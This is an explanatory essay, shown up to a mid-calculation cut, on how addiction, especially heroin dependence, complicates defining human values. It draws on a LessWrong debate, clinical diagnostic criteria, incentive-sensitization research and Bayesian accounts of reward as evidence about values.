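# Addiction and the definition of human values

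## The problem addiction poses for defining human values

Addiction is persistent drug use despite severe harm to the user, often against the user's own wish to stop. A person with an addiction can want a drug more than anything else and also wish not to want it, and it isn't obvious which of these desires shows what the person values. Definitions of "values" that work well enough for hobbies and careers tend to have strange implications when applied to addiction.

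The problem came up recently in an argument on the internet forum LessWrong. In his essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), AI researcher John Wentworth proposed that a person's values are roughly whatever stirs yearning when the person imagines it, while "goodness" is roughly whatever other people say one should value. A commenter replied with two cases.

The commenter compared two men who each have a powerful desire that their society strongly condemns. One is addicted to heroin. He can't imagine anything he wants as much as more heroin, and he no longer longs for the things he used to. The other is gay, in a society that condemns gay romance and sex. Both men may repeatedly try to suppress their desire and fail. The commenter pointed out that Wentworth's definitions put the two men in exactly the same position, because each has a value that conflicts with his culture's idea of goodness.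 The commenter thought this must be a mistake, and that an accurate account of values should distinguish between the two.

The commenter invited readers to replace the gay man's desire with a sexual fetish that the commenter disapproves of and would like society to stigmatise. The difference between the cases should remain, which would show that it doesn't depend on the commenter liking gay relationships and disliking heroin. The commenter also allowed that Wentworth could say the cases really are alike, but then they would be disagreeing about the men, not about the word "values".

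The commenter sketched an answer that distinguishes what a man wants from what he wants to want, and said he can have false beliefs about either. On this view, the heroin user who hates himself for his habit is right about what he wants to want, while the gay man who hates himself is wrong about it, even if he says and believes that he wants to be rid of his desire. This is suggestive, but the commenter gave no way to check which man's belief is true, which is most of the difficulty. Wentworth had not replied to the comment by late March 2026, although he told another reader that drugs like heroin already make it possible to overwrite one's values.

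### Desire, preference, value and approval

Some of the disagreement in the comments on Wentworth's essay was about terminology. More than one reader thought that what he called values were really desires. One of them holds helping sick friends as a considered value, yet feels no yearning at the thought of buying groceries for a sick friend and leaving them on the doorstep, and mostly finds it annoying.

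Suppose a woman with this value gets a call from a sick friend on a cold evening, and her felt desire is for the sofa. A desire is a state that moves a person towards something, and a felt desire is the pull or longing the person notices when meeting or imagining it. As another reader observed, desires don't always come with a feeling. A person can care a great deal about having a room to sleep in and feel next to nothing when thinking about it.

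To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, and economists often infer the ranking directly from what people do. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a preference in this technical sense as a function that takes the state of the person and the state of the world and returns a decision between the options. If a woman gets up from the sofa and drives to the shop, she preferred the errand to staying on the sofa, whatever her reasons or mood. Ignoring these makes it easier to build economic models but harder to find out what she cares about.

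People disagree about what a value is, so any description at this stage has to be loose. Roughly, a value is something that a person treats as important fairly consistently, and that still influences their choices when other things compete with it. One reader of Wentworth's essay described it as the thing that helps a person navigate trade-offs. Helping sick friends fits this description. If the woman stayed at home, she would probably feel that she had neglected something important, not just that she had missed a drive.

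A person endorses a desire when they approve of it on reflection. The woman may be glad that she wants to help her friends but indifferent to her longing for the sofa. That longing is a first-order desire, meaning a desire for something other than her own desires. If she wishes she were less lazy, she has a second-order desire, which is a desire to have or not to have a certain desire.

Social approval comes from other people. Her parents may have taught her that decent people look after the sick, and her friends may praise her for going. Her own endorsement agrees with theirs if she has come to believe the lesson herself, but not if she goes only to avoid gossip, even though the errand looks the same from the outside.

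The heroin user feels a desire for heroin, and on any day that he uses, he also prefers it. Society disapproves, and he apparently doesn't endorse the desire himself. The gay man feels a desire for men, and society disapproves of that too. His preferences depend on whether he acts on the desire or hides it. His endorsement is uncertain, because he may have thought about his desire and rejected it, or he may only have absorbed the rejection of everyone around him, and he may not know which.

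### How clinicians define addiction

Clinicians describe people like the heroin user more carefully than the comment does. Their usual term is substance use disorder, and the standard American criteria come from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. Its fifth edition dates from 2013, and the 2022 revision is the current manual, according to a Psychiatric Times (2026) report on plans for a successor. For heroin and related drugs, *Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder* quotes the core of the definition as "a problematic pattern of opioid use leading to clinically significant impairment or distress".

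Drexel University's *Substance-Related Disorders* lists 11 symptoms of substance use disorder. Two or three symptoms make the disorder mild, four or five make it moderate, and six or more make it severe. Some of these symptoms are much more relevant to the question of values than others.

| What the criteria concern | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Craving | A craving, or a strong desire or urge to use |
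| Trying to stop | A persistent desire, or unsuccessful efforts, to cut down or control use |
| Harm | Failing in major duties at work, school or home; continuing despite social problems; giving up important activities; using in physically dangerous situations; continuing despite knowing of a health problem that the drug probably causes or worsens |
| Other signs | Taking more, or for longer, than intended; spending a great deal of time on the drug; tolerance; withdrawal |

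The American Psychiatric Association's *What Is a Substance Use Disorder?* groups craving and failed attempts to cut down under impaired control. According to *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders*, earlier editions of the DSM mentioned craving as a feature of the disorder, but DSM-5 was the first to count it as a criterion, partly because of its link with relapse.

No single symptom is required for the diagnosis. Nine of the criteria mention neither craving nor a wish to cut down, and meeting any six of them is enough for a severe disorder. Someone could therefore have a severe disorder without the kind of inner conflict described in the comment. The diagnosis therefore doesn't establish whether a person has such a conflict or which side of it they are on.

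Still, the conflict is common among people in treatment. Nitta, Shibasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics and drinking patterns among treatment‐seeking patients with alcohol use disorder*, assessed 354 patients at 15 specialist institutions in Japan. About four fifths had a severe disorder. Of all 354, 89.0% had a persistent wish to cut down or had tried and failed to do so, 76.6% had cravings, and 80.5% had kept drinking despite knowing of a health problem that alcohol had probably caused or worsened. Most were inpatients, though, and people who enter treatment and agree to join a study are more likely than others to want to drink less.

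Outside the clinic, attitudes toward quitting are more mixed. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for substance use and mental health, estimated from a national survey that 44.6 million Americans aged 12 or older (15.3%) had a substance use disorder in 2025. Among people who felt they needed treatment but hadn't received it, 68.4% said one reason was that they weren't ready to stop or cut back, and 41.4% cited worry about what others would think or say. So a person can see a need for help and not yet want to give up the drug, and such a person is more conflicted than the commenter's heroin user.

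Most of those 44.6 million people are also in a different situation from his. The Addiction Policy Forum classes 54.1% of the cases as mild and 22.5%, or about ten million, as severe. Philosophers who write about addiction nearly always mean severe cases. The diagnosis of dependence in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, fits their usage better. ICD-11 separates dependence from harmful use, and *Neurobiological Mechanisms of Action of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)* summarises the defining features of dependence as impaired control, giving the drug priority over other activities, and continuing to use it despite bad outcomes.

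The clinical idea of craving doesn't quite separate the two men. Addiction specialists generally distinguish craving from normal desire by its being involuntary and unwanted, according to *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*. But the gay man did not choose his attraction either, and while he is ashamed of it he may well not want it. According to the same article, craving in addiction also outlasts deprivation and dominates other rewards. That dominance is closer to what the commenter described in the heroin user, whose old pleasures had stopped attracting him, but it is unclear whether it is enough to distinguish him from the gay man.

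### Values, welfare and morality

What a person values is different from what is good for that person, which philosophers call welfare or well-being, and from what is morally right. Many people would distinguish heroin addiction from love between men by saying that heroin wrecks lives and love between men does not. That is true and may turn out to be relevant, but by itself it doesn't show what a person values.

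The grocery errand shows that what a person values can differ from what is good for her and from what is right. Suppose the friend has flu, and the woman catches it and loses a week's pay. The visit was bad for her, but she still valued helping her friend. Or suppose she had promised to collect a neighbour's child at the same hour and left the child waiting. Then going to her friend may have been wrong, even though she valued it.

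The risk of overdose affects the heroin user's welfare, and if he steals from his sister to pay for the drug, that is a moral matter. Neither fact settles whether he values heroin, because people can value what harms them or others. A reader of Wentworth's essay brought up a sadist who enjoys torturing animals, and another reader sensibly answered that describing what would serve such a person's values is not the same as approving of them. The same distinction applies to the gay man. Even if his neighbours were right that gay sex is wrong, that would not show that he doesn't value it. The commenter's swap with a disliked fetish is useful because it takes the reader's moral approval out of the comparison.

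Separating the three as a starting point doesn't prove that they are unrelated, and some theories deliberately join them. One commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguished what people desire from what is desirable, and noted that economists commonly equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. The commenter also warned against treating everything good as morally good, since healthy food and good conversation are good things to want but not obviously moral ones. Addiction makes the economists' view harder to defend. If a heroin user's purchases reveal his preferences, and satisfying his preferences makes him better off, then a cheap and steady supply of heroin benefits him. Some people would accept that conclusion. Anyone who doesn't has to explain which of his preferences don't count, and why.

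### What a definition of values is for

In ethics, the question comes up whenever one person has to respect or help another. Suppose the heroin user's brother finds the user's supply and wonders whether to flush it. If heroin is among the user's values, the brother would be overriding them. If the user values being free of it, the brother may be helping him get what he cares about, though by high-handed means. Now suppose the gay man's brother offers to find him a wife. He could also say that he is helping a man become what he says he wants to be. Most people think he would be making a terrible mistake, and a definition of values should help explain what the mistake is. Questions about responsibility also depend on this definition, since people tend to blame someone more for an act that expresses what he cares about than for one he fought against.

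Researchers who study welfare need a definition of human values if they measure how well people's lives are going by whether people get what they want. They must decide which wants count: those people feel, those they act on, or those they would keep after thinking it over. This decision makes little difference for most purchases, but it can determine whether buying a drug counts as a gain or a loss.

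Work on AI systems meant to learn and serve human values also needs a definition of those values. Sotala argues that the standard concept of preference cannot provide one, partly because it cannot easily account for a person who wants a drug and also wants not to want it.

The main candidates are these six:

- A person's values are what the person feels drawn to, as Wentworth proposes.
- Choices reveal values, so that what people pick when they have to give something up for it is the best guide to what they care about.
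- To value something is to want to want it, which makes values a matter of second-order desire.
- Values are judgements: a person values what he or she believes to be good or worth pursuing, even on days when the belief stirs no desire.
- What counts is informed desire, meaning what people would want, or want for themselves, if they had full information and thought clearly.
- Values belong to a culture first, and consist of the ideals that it teaches its members to want or to live up to.

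## How dependence changes what a person finds rewarding

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers would have said that a heroin user started taking the drug because it felt good and, once his body had adapted to it, continued because stopping felt terrible. On this explanation, his desire for heroin is unusually strong but otherwise ordinary, since he is pursuing pleasure or escaping pain.

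Pleasure and withdrawal don't fully explain addiction. People become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many people also start using again months after detoxification, when they no longer feel any withdrawal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the theory, which Robinson and Berridge first proposed in 1993, that drugs can make some people want them more and more without becoming any more enjoyable. If that is right, a heroin user could want heroin above everything else and get rather little enjoyment from it.

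### The incentive-sensitization theory

The theory starts from sensitization, in which a drug's effect grows with repeated use rather than weakening, as it does in tolerance. In the 1980s, researchers gave animals repeated doses of amphetamine or cocaine and found that later doses made the animals move more, and released more dopamine, than early ones had. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and the dopamine pathway most relevant here, the mesolimbic pathway, runs from the midbrain to areas involved in motivation, such as the nucleus accumbens.

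How much an animal sensitizes depends partly on the pattern of use. Rats that take cocaine in bursts with pauses between them, as most human users do, sensitize more than rats with continuous access for six hours a day. Genes, sex, hormones and past stress also make a large difference. Robinson and Berridge therefore apply their theory only to vulnerable people. They cite estimates that 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4% of those prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who don't become addicted take drugs for company, pleasure or relief, and can stop.

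In people who do sensitize, the change lasts for months or years after the last dose. After heavy use, tolerance and withdrawal can mask it for days or weeks. This may be one reason craving is often stronger after a month of abstinence than in the first few days.

The theory also depends on Robinson and Berridge's claim that dopamine gives a reward, or a cue for it, the power to grab attention and attract. They had once shared the common assumption that dopamine produces the pleasure of a reward. But if it did, sensitized users would enjoy their drugs more and could make do with less, which is not what addiction looks like. They call the power to attract incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks, to distinguish it from everyday wanting. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains, everyday wanting has a goal that the person could state, whereas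 "wanting" is tied less to goals than to cues. The woman who decides to visit her sick friend wants to do so in the everyday sense, while a smoker whose eyes keep returning to someone else's cigarettes "wants" one even if he has decided not to smoke.

On this account, a sensitized person responds to drug cues with more dopamine and so more "wanting", while the pleasure of the drug stays the same or declines. The response comes in bursts. The sight of a syringe or a vivid memory can set it off, and stress or excitement makes it stronger. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes in the middle of a long flight, but start to as landing approaches. Someone who has given up heroin might feel free of it for weeks, then feel an intense urge on the street where he used to buy it.

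### Evidence that "wanting" and liking separate

The earliest evidence came from rats with almost no dopamine, studied by Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* and later by Berridge and Robinson (1998) in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*. The experimenters used a neurotoxin to destroy the rats' dopamine projections, and some rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. The experimenters then put a sweet solution directly into the rats' mouths and watched their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and the dopamine-depleted rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. After they were trained to dislike the taste, they gaped at it instead. So they could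 still like a taste and learn to dislike it, even though they would do nothing to get it.

Lip-licking is only behaviour, and rats can't report whether they feel pleasure, but studies of people support the same conclusion. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, drugs that block dopamine receptors and diets that reduce dopamine release lower people's reported desire for more food or more of a drug, but not their ratings of the pleasure. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek out rewards.

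The puzzle in addiction is why people pursue a drug beyond the pleasure it gives. Robinson and Berridge describe a study that Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin reported in 1992, in which cocaine users could press one of two buttons to receive an infusion. On one day the choice was between saline and a dose of cocaine so low that it produced no pleasure, no arousal and no detectable effect on the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons gave placebo, and often insisted that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, people with a history of opioid addiction worked for a low dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but wouldn't work for an actual placebo.

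These users had no conscious desire for the thing they were choosing, which is a problem for anyone trying to discover what people want by asking them. It is less clear how much the result explains about addiction, because the doses were tiny and a full dose, which users certainly notice, may motivate them differently. The users may also have simply learned to press a particular button, without any motivation to get cocaine.

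The best long-term evidence in people concerns alcohol. In *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, King, Vena and colleagues (2021) recruited 190 young adults in Chicago, both light and heavy drinkers. Each participant received a strong dose of alcohol in one laboratory session and a placebo in another, without knowing which was which. Several times over the next three hours, they rated how much they liked the effect and how much they wanted more of the drink. The researchers repeated the test five and ten years later with most of the group. By then, 39 people had alcohol use disorder.

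At the start, those 39 already liked alcohol more and wanted more of it than the others did. Over the decade their wanting ratings rose further, by a statistically significant amount. Their liking ratings also rose, but not significantly, and when the researchers instead grouped people by how their symptoms had developed, liking stayed high without increasing. The study is good evidence that pleasure doesn't fade as people develop a drinking problem, but weaker evidence that it doesn't grow, because a rise that misses statistical significance in a group of 39 may still be real. Only nine of the 39 had a severe disorder. Also, "would you like more?" asks about conscious, everyday wanting, so the answers are at best an indirect measure of the "wanting" in the theory.

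Rats can be made to seek out something that still appears to hurt them. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala respond to light, then placed the rats in a chamber with an electrified rod. A laser activated those neurons whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept away and often tried to bury it. The stimulated rats kept returning and took an average of five shocks on the first day and eight on the third, though they flinched each time, just as the controls did. They climbed over a barrier to reach the rod, and worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with it.

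One explanation is that the laser dulled the pain. Warlow and colleagues think this played at most a small part, because the rats flinched normally and the same stimulation increased their fear in a different test, where they couldn't avoid the shocks. Another explanation is that the rats enjoyed the stimulation itself and put up with the shocks to get it. A follow-up study, *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025), found that about 60% of rats would work for the laser alone, but the rats that wouldn't were nearly as attracted to the rod as those that would. Stimulating only the neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, D1, was enough to produce the attraction. Rats stimulated this way took about 14 shocks a session, while controls took fewer than two.

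The rats seemed fascinated by the rod itself rather than drawn to the pain of its shocks. They sniffed at it and sometimes held a paw back from it. Their attraction mostly disappeared when the experimenters turned the laser off, whereas sensitization in drug users is thought to last for years. The experiments show that a brain can drive an animal to strongly pursue something unpleasant, but not that this usually happens in addiction. Robinson and Berridge themselves suspect that people want a drug they don't like at all only in a few extreme cases.

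### Urges caused by Parkinson's medication

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then develop strong new urges to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex. Robinson and Berridge put the proportion at up to 45%, based on *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018), which followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46.1% would develop one within five years. The estimate was 51.5% for patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4% for those who never had.

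Most other estimates of serious problems are lower, partly because researchers count differently. Fewer of Corvol's patients were affected at any one time: 19.7% at the start and 32.8% after five years. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, also found about 45%, but its list of behaviours included excessive hobbies, and only 4.2% of patients reported pathological gambling. In Luxembourg, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found problems in 15.4% of patients on agonists and 6.9% of those not on them. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found these disorders in 12.7% of patients and 1.6% of people without Parkinson's.

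None of these studies assigned treatment at random, so patients on agonists may have differed from the others before treatment. But Corvol and colleagues found that the risk rose with both dose and length of treatment, and that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug. That pattern is hard to explain unless the drug was causing most of the urges.

Some patients who take L-dopa crave the drug itself and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. In one brain-imaging study that Robinson and Berridge cite, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released in such patients correlated with how much they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it. This is close to what the theory predicts, and these patients started taking the drug because a doctor told them to, not to get high.

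### Withdrawal, habit and weakened self-control

Opponent-process theory is a more precise modern form of the older explanation that people with addiction are mainly escaping distress. A drug first produces a pleasant response, and the brain then produces an unpleasant one that brings mood back towards neutral. With repeated use, the unpleasant response grows larger and lasts longer while the pleasant one doesn't change, so the user gets less from each dose and feels worse after it. The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues attribute the unpleasant response largely to a stress chemical, corticotropin-releasing factor, in and around the amygdala. Their theory explains tolerance well, and also why some users say they now take the drug just to feel normal.

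Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve withdrawal or other distress, but they argue that relieving the distress doesn't end the addiction. Withdrawal fades within days or weeks, but people remain liable to relapse for years, and many relapses happen when the person isn't distressed. They add that pleasant rewards such as food also trigger the release of a stress chemical, and that rats given this chemical in certain brain areas pursue rewards harder without seeming upset.

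Koob's side answers that sensitization may matter early in addiction while distress takes over later. The Chicago study counts somewhat against this, since drinkers who developed a disorder went on enjoying alcohol. But King and colleagues allow that a loss of reward might take more than a decade to appear, or occur only in people prone to low mood or severe withdrawal. *Drinking motives among patients with alcohol use disorder*, which followed patients for two years, has the same limitation. The patients' most common main motive was enhancement, or drinking for the pleasant effects rather than to cope, but they had few symptoms of anxiety or depression. Distress is probably the main problem for some people and not for others.

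Habit theories start from the observation that much drug use looks automatic. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. Finishing food had become his cue to light a cigarette. Modern habit theorists, including Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, test for habits by making a reward less valuable and seeing whether an animal keeps working for it. They propose that as addiction develops, control of drug-seeking shifts to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in learned sequences of movement. On this view, a person may keep seeking a drug after it has stopped being worth having.

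Robinson and Berridge think habit explains too little about addiction. An animal might keep working for a devalued reward out of habit, but it might also do so because it intensely "wants" the reward, and the dorsolateral striatum contributes to "wanting" as well as to habits. More importantly, buying heroin often takes planning and improvisation rather than routine, since the user may have to find money, track down a new dealer and negotiate a price.

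Everitt has suggested that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge think he concedes their point by bringing motivation back in. Robbins disagrees. He thinks the feeling of "must do" may be a rationalisation, and compares addictive habits to the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which people feel compelled to perform without being motivated to. Other habit theorists accept that the person has a motive, which they say is to escape the discomfort of not acting. The tic comparison seems to fit absent-mindedly lighting a cigarette much better than spending an afternoon raising money for heroin. Habit probably explains part of addiction, especially with drugs that are cheap and always within reach.

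Another possibility is that the urges are not so unusual and restraint has failed. There is considerable evidence that people with addiction have impairments in the parts of the frontal cortex that support self-control, whether the drug caused them or they were there before. Robinson and Berridge agree, and wrote in 2000 that drugs could increase "wanting" while damaging judgement about the consequences. They still give priority to "wanting", because it produces the urges that self-control has to restrain. Someone who emphasises self-control could reply that many people resist strong urges, so the urge alone can't explain why a person with addiction acts on it. The same people may have both stronger urges and weaker self-control. Rats that are especially attracted to reward cues, for example, also tend to have weaker control over their attention.

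Which explanation is right makes some difference to a definition of values. If distress drives the heroin user, heroin is a means to relief, and he might lose interest in it if he could get relief some other way. If habit drives him, his use may not express any current desire. If his self-control has failed, he may want heroin no more than many people who manage to refuse it. Only incentive sensitization implies that the desire itself has grown out of proportion to anything he gets from the drug.

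### Does the theory apply to heroin?

Most of the original evidence for incentive sensitization came from cocaine and amphetamine, which act directly on dopamine. Heroin acts mainly on opioid receptors, and some researchers think the theory doesn't cover it. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) set out their critics' case and reply to it.

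The critics rely partly on brain scans that use a tracer which binds to dopamine receptors. When neurons release dopamine, it displaces some of the tracer. In one such study, 50 milligrams of heroin gave people with heroin addiction a euphoric high but had no measurable effect on dopamine. The same research group repeated the result and also found that dopamine wasn't released when people expected heroin or craved it in response to cues. The psychopharmacologist David Nutt and his colleagues concluded that dopamine plays a smaller role, if any, in opioid addiction than in stimulant addiction. Aldo Badiani and his colleagues also suggest that the two kinds of addiction work differently, because people and rats both prefer to take opioids at home and cocaine in more stimulating places.

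In reply, Robinson and Berridge argue that the scans are insensitive. By one estimate, dopamine has to increase fivefold to displace 10% of the tracer. The people in the negative studies were taking methadone and were scanned 24 hours after a dose, when tolerance and withdrawal could have masked sensitization. Two other studies, of people who weren't dependent on opioids, did find that opioids released dopamine. One used morphine, which displaced 8–9% of the tracer, and the other used the synthetic opioid remifentanil. The settings where people like to take a drug also don't explain why some of them can't give it up.

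Robinson and Berridge also point out that their theory is mainly about cues, and many studies have found that heroin cues, such as pictures of the drug, activate the relevant brain regions in heroin users and make them crave it. This is a fair reply to critics who look only at the drug's direct effects. But the scans in these studies measure general brain activity, not dopamine, and the study that looked for dopamine release in response to heroin cues didn't find it. Robinson and Berridge concede that nobody has shown that heroin itself raises dopamine in humans. Animal studies support them better, since heroin cues activate dopamine neurons in rats. For now it is reasonable to think that heroin users often develop excessive cue-triggered craving, but it is less certain that dopamine is responsible.

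### Shared changes and the loss of ordinary rewards

The change most widely shared across addictions seems to be a heightened response to cues for the particular thing the person is addicted to. Researchers have found it with many drugs, and also in some compulsive gamblers, some people who binge on food and some who seek treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour. Even this isn't universal among heavy users, since many may never become sensitized. Addictions vary a good deal in other ways. Opioids and alcohol cause strong tolerance and withdrawal, while cocaine causes much less withdrawal. Impulsive people are more prone to take stimulants, but apparently not opioids.

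It is harder to establish whether ordinary rewards lose their appeal, as they had for the commenter's heroin user. Nora Volkow and her colleagues argued in 2016 that addiction weakens dopamine release, making the brain less responsive to all rewards. Some studies have found fewer available D2 dopamine receptors in people with addiction. Robinson and Berridge object that other studies haven't, and that fewer receptors may be a consequence of heavy drug use, not the cause of addiction. The second point is a good objection to a theory of what causes addiction, but it matters less here, because if heavy use dulls the appeal of other rewards, the user has lost something even if that loss didn't cause the addiction.

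What an addicted person has lost depends on what dopamine does. If it drives "wanting" and not pleasure, they might stop longing for a meal with friends but still enjoy it once there. Parkinson's patients similarly enjoy a milkshake they would never have gone to get.

Heroin may instead draw a person away from other rewards without dulling them. Warlow and colleagues offered rats a choice between sugar and cocaine. Control rats chose them about equally. Rats that received laser stimulation of the brain only with cocaine pursued cocaine and ignored the sugar, and rats that received it only with sugar did the reverse. By the fourth day, both groups chose the laser-paired reward 87% of the time, although nothing had made the other reward worse. The heroin user's report fits both possibilities, and he may not be able to tell which is true of him. If heroin has only drawn him away from his old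 pleasures, they might appeal to him again fairly soon after the craving eases.

### The sense in which addiction is compulsive

Some theorists deny that addiction is ever compulsive and regard drug use as a choice like any other. Robinson and Berridge agree that it isn't compulsive in one traditional sense, because people with addiction can often resist for a while, cut down in response to rewards or threats, and choose when to use. Aristotle's example of compulsion in this sense was a man who is carried off by the wind and contributes nothing to what happens.

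They propose that addiction involves motivational compulsion instead. This kind of compulsion distorts the process of choosing rather than overriding the person's choice, so the person does choose the drug. They compare it to starvation. Starving people dream about food, can't keep their attention off it, and find it nearly irresistible when it is in front of them. They may turn it down once or many times, but few could do so indefinitely. Someone recovering from addiction may face a similar series of temptations, and a single lapse can start a binge.

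The comparison conveys how strong the urge is, but it doesn't show that the urge is foreign to the person. A starving man's desire for food is as compulsive as any, and hardly anyone would say he doesn't really want to eat. So even if the heroin user's desire is compulsive in this sense, it could still be among his values.

### Whether "wanting" or liking is valuing

In ordinary life, "wanting" and liking mostly go together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes their separation as a departure from the norm, often involving artificial interference with dopamine or a condition such as addiction. So for most people and most things, it makes little difference whether a definition of values is based on what attracts a person or what the person enjoys, but for a heroin user it may make a large difference.

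The experiments don't justify treating a heroin user's craving as the malfunction and his enjoyment as the guide to what he values. People enjoy many things they don't much care about, and a woman who leaves groceries on her sick friend's doorstep can care about doing it while finding it annoying. Even if the heroin user still enjoys heroin as much as he ever did, that doesn't settle whether he values it.

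"Wanting", as it stands, doesn't define a person's values either. The cocaine users "wanted" an infusion they believed was salt water, and it would be odd to call that one of their values. But the same dopamine system also drives the pursuit of food and sex, so tracing a desire to dopamine doesn't discredit it. The gay man's attraction to men and his neighbour's attraction to his wife presumably both depend on this system too.

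These experiments also did not measure whether people approved of their own desires. King and colleagues asked drinkers whether they would like more alcohol, but not whether they were glad to want it. Of those who developed a disorder, 49% had sought help with their drinking or seriously considered it, compared with 8% of the others. Many of those with a disorder presumably wanted another drink but also wanted to drink less, and ratings of wanting or liking could not establish which desire reflected what they valued.

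## The view that values are what we feel drawn to

Wentworth would presumably tell such a drinker to imagine the next drink, then imagine drinking less, and notice which they long for more. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he calls this feeling "yumminess", a yearning that comes with a sense that one would be more complete with the thing imagined. He offers this only as a rough guide. He writes that nobody knows quite what human values are, or whether they are a single kind of thing. But if something in the mind makes certain outcomes seem worth pursuing, longing is probably what it feels like.

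By this test, Wentworth's own values include a great night of dancing, good sex, fighting with friends, and a mathematical theory of how minds are structured. When he first imagines the theory, he feels slightly reluctant because he has tried to produce one and failed. The longing comes once he sets that aside and pictures the finished theory. Similarly, the reader who felt no yearning at the thought of delivering groceries to a sick friend might feel it when picturing the friend fed and recovering instead of the drive across town. Wentworth adds that a person's values are the things that trigger the feeling, not the feeling itself, so a device that supplied good feelings on demand wouldn't automatically give people what they value.

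Parents, teachers, religious figures and books taught Wentworth that "goodness" included not stealing, sharing his things and not picking his nose. Some of these rules help people trust one another. Others spread because some people are easily disgusted, and a few, he suspects, because they make children easier to manage. Goodness and values can overlap. For many people, love for a child or a partner is their largest value, and some people think goodness is that kind of love.

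What people feel drawn to can also conflict with what they or others say they value, and gay men are one of Wentworth's examples. Condemnation usually leaves a man's attraction to men in place and makes him ashamed of it, or makes him hide it and feel alone. Wentworth calls this tying oneself in knots. If the man's statements or his neighbours' settled what he values, he might turn out to value celibacy. Wentworth's account handles this case well because it can count the attraction among the man's values and trace the shame to the people around him.

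Wentworth doesn't recommend acting on every longing. He imagines a man called Albert, who realises that goodness is mostly other people's messages, rejects all of it and does whatever feels yummiest at the time. If Albert has little empathy, he cheats people whenever it's convenient, and they shut him out. If he is bad at thinking ahead, he is broke within a few years. He may also end up unemployed, in prison or very sick. Wentworth advises keeping the parts of goodness that a person needs to satisfy their values in the long run, and dropping the rest.

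Many heroin users have troubles like Albert's, but the advice doesn't help much with heroin. It is about how to get what one values, so it gives a user reason to avoid heroin only if heroin keeps him from other things he longs for. The commenter's heroin user no longer longs for other things, so by this advice he should find a safe and steady supply.

The test is also less reliable for him than for most people, because it involves having a vivid thought, which can itself set off craving in a sensitized user. He might also get a different answer near his dealer than at home.

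### Reward as evidence about values

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had worked out a more careful version a year earlier in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). The post starts from the fact that people make mistakes about their own values. Someone gets what he thought he wanted and finds it disappointing, or decides that an ambition he pursued for years was only a social script. He is correcting a belief about his values, so there must be something for that belief to be right or wrong about. Wentworth and Lorell therefore distinguish a person's values from what he claims to want, what he chooses, and the bliss or dopamine of the moment. All of these can be useful signs of his values, but they sometimes mislead.

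They propose that reward, roughly the brain's signals that something is good or bad, corrects these beliefs. Their example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Someone tries it without knowing what it is, enjoys it and concludes that it's good. Then he learns he is eating larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When another person tells him that escamoles are very healthy, he raises his estimate again without any new feeling, because he already believes he values health. Finally he reflects that he has an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth, which would produce disgust whatever he valued. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about his values, so he partly restores his original opinion of the dish.

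This last step is an instance of explaining away. When either of two causes could have produced an observation, learning that one was at work makes the other less likely. Wentworth and Lorell apply the idea to drugs in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). They compare reward to a television showing an invented object. If half the screen turns solid blue, a viewer concludes that the screen is faulty rather than that half the object has become a blue square, because screens often fail that way. Someone who feels a drug rush should likewise conclude that the drug is interfering with their reward signals, not that their values have suddenly changed.

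The posts contain no numbers, but invented ones make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.2 probability that he values rock climbing. If he does, the probability that he will enjoy trying it is 0.9, and if he doesn't, it is 0.1. He tries it and enjoys it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he values climbing is now:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

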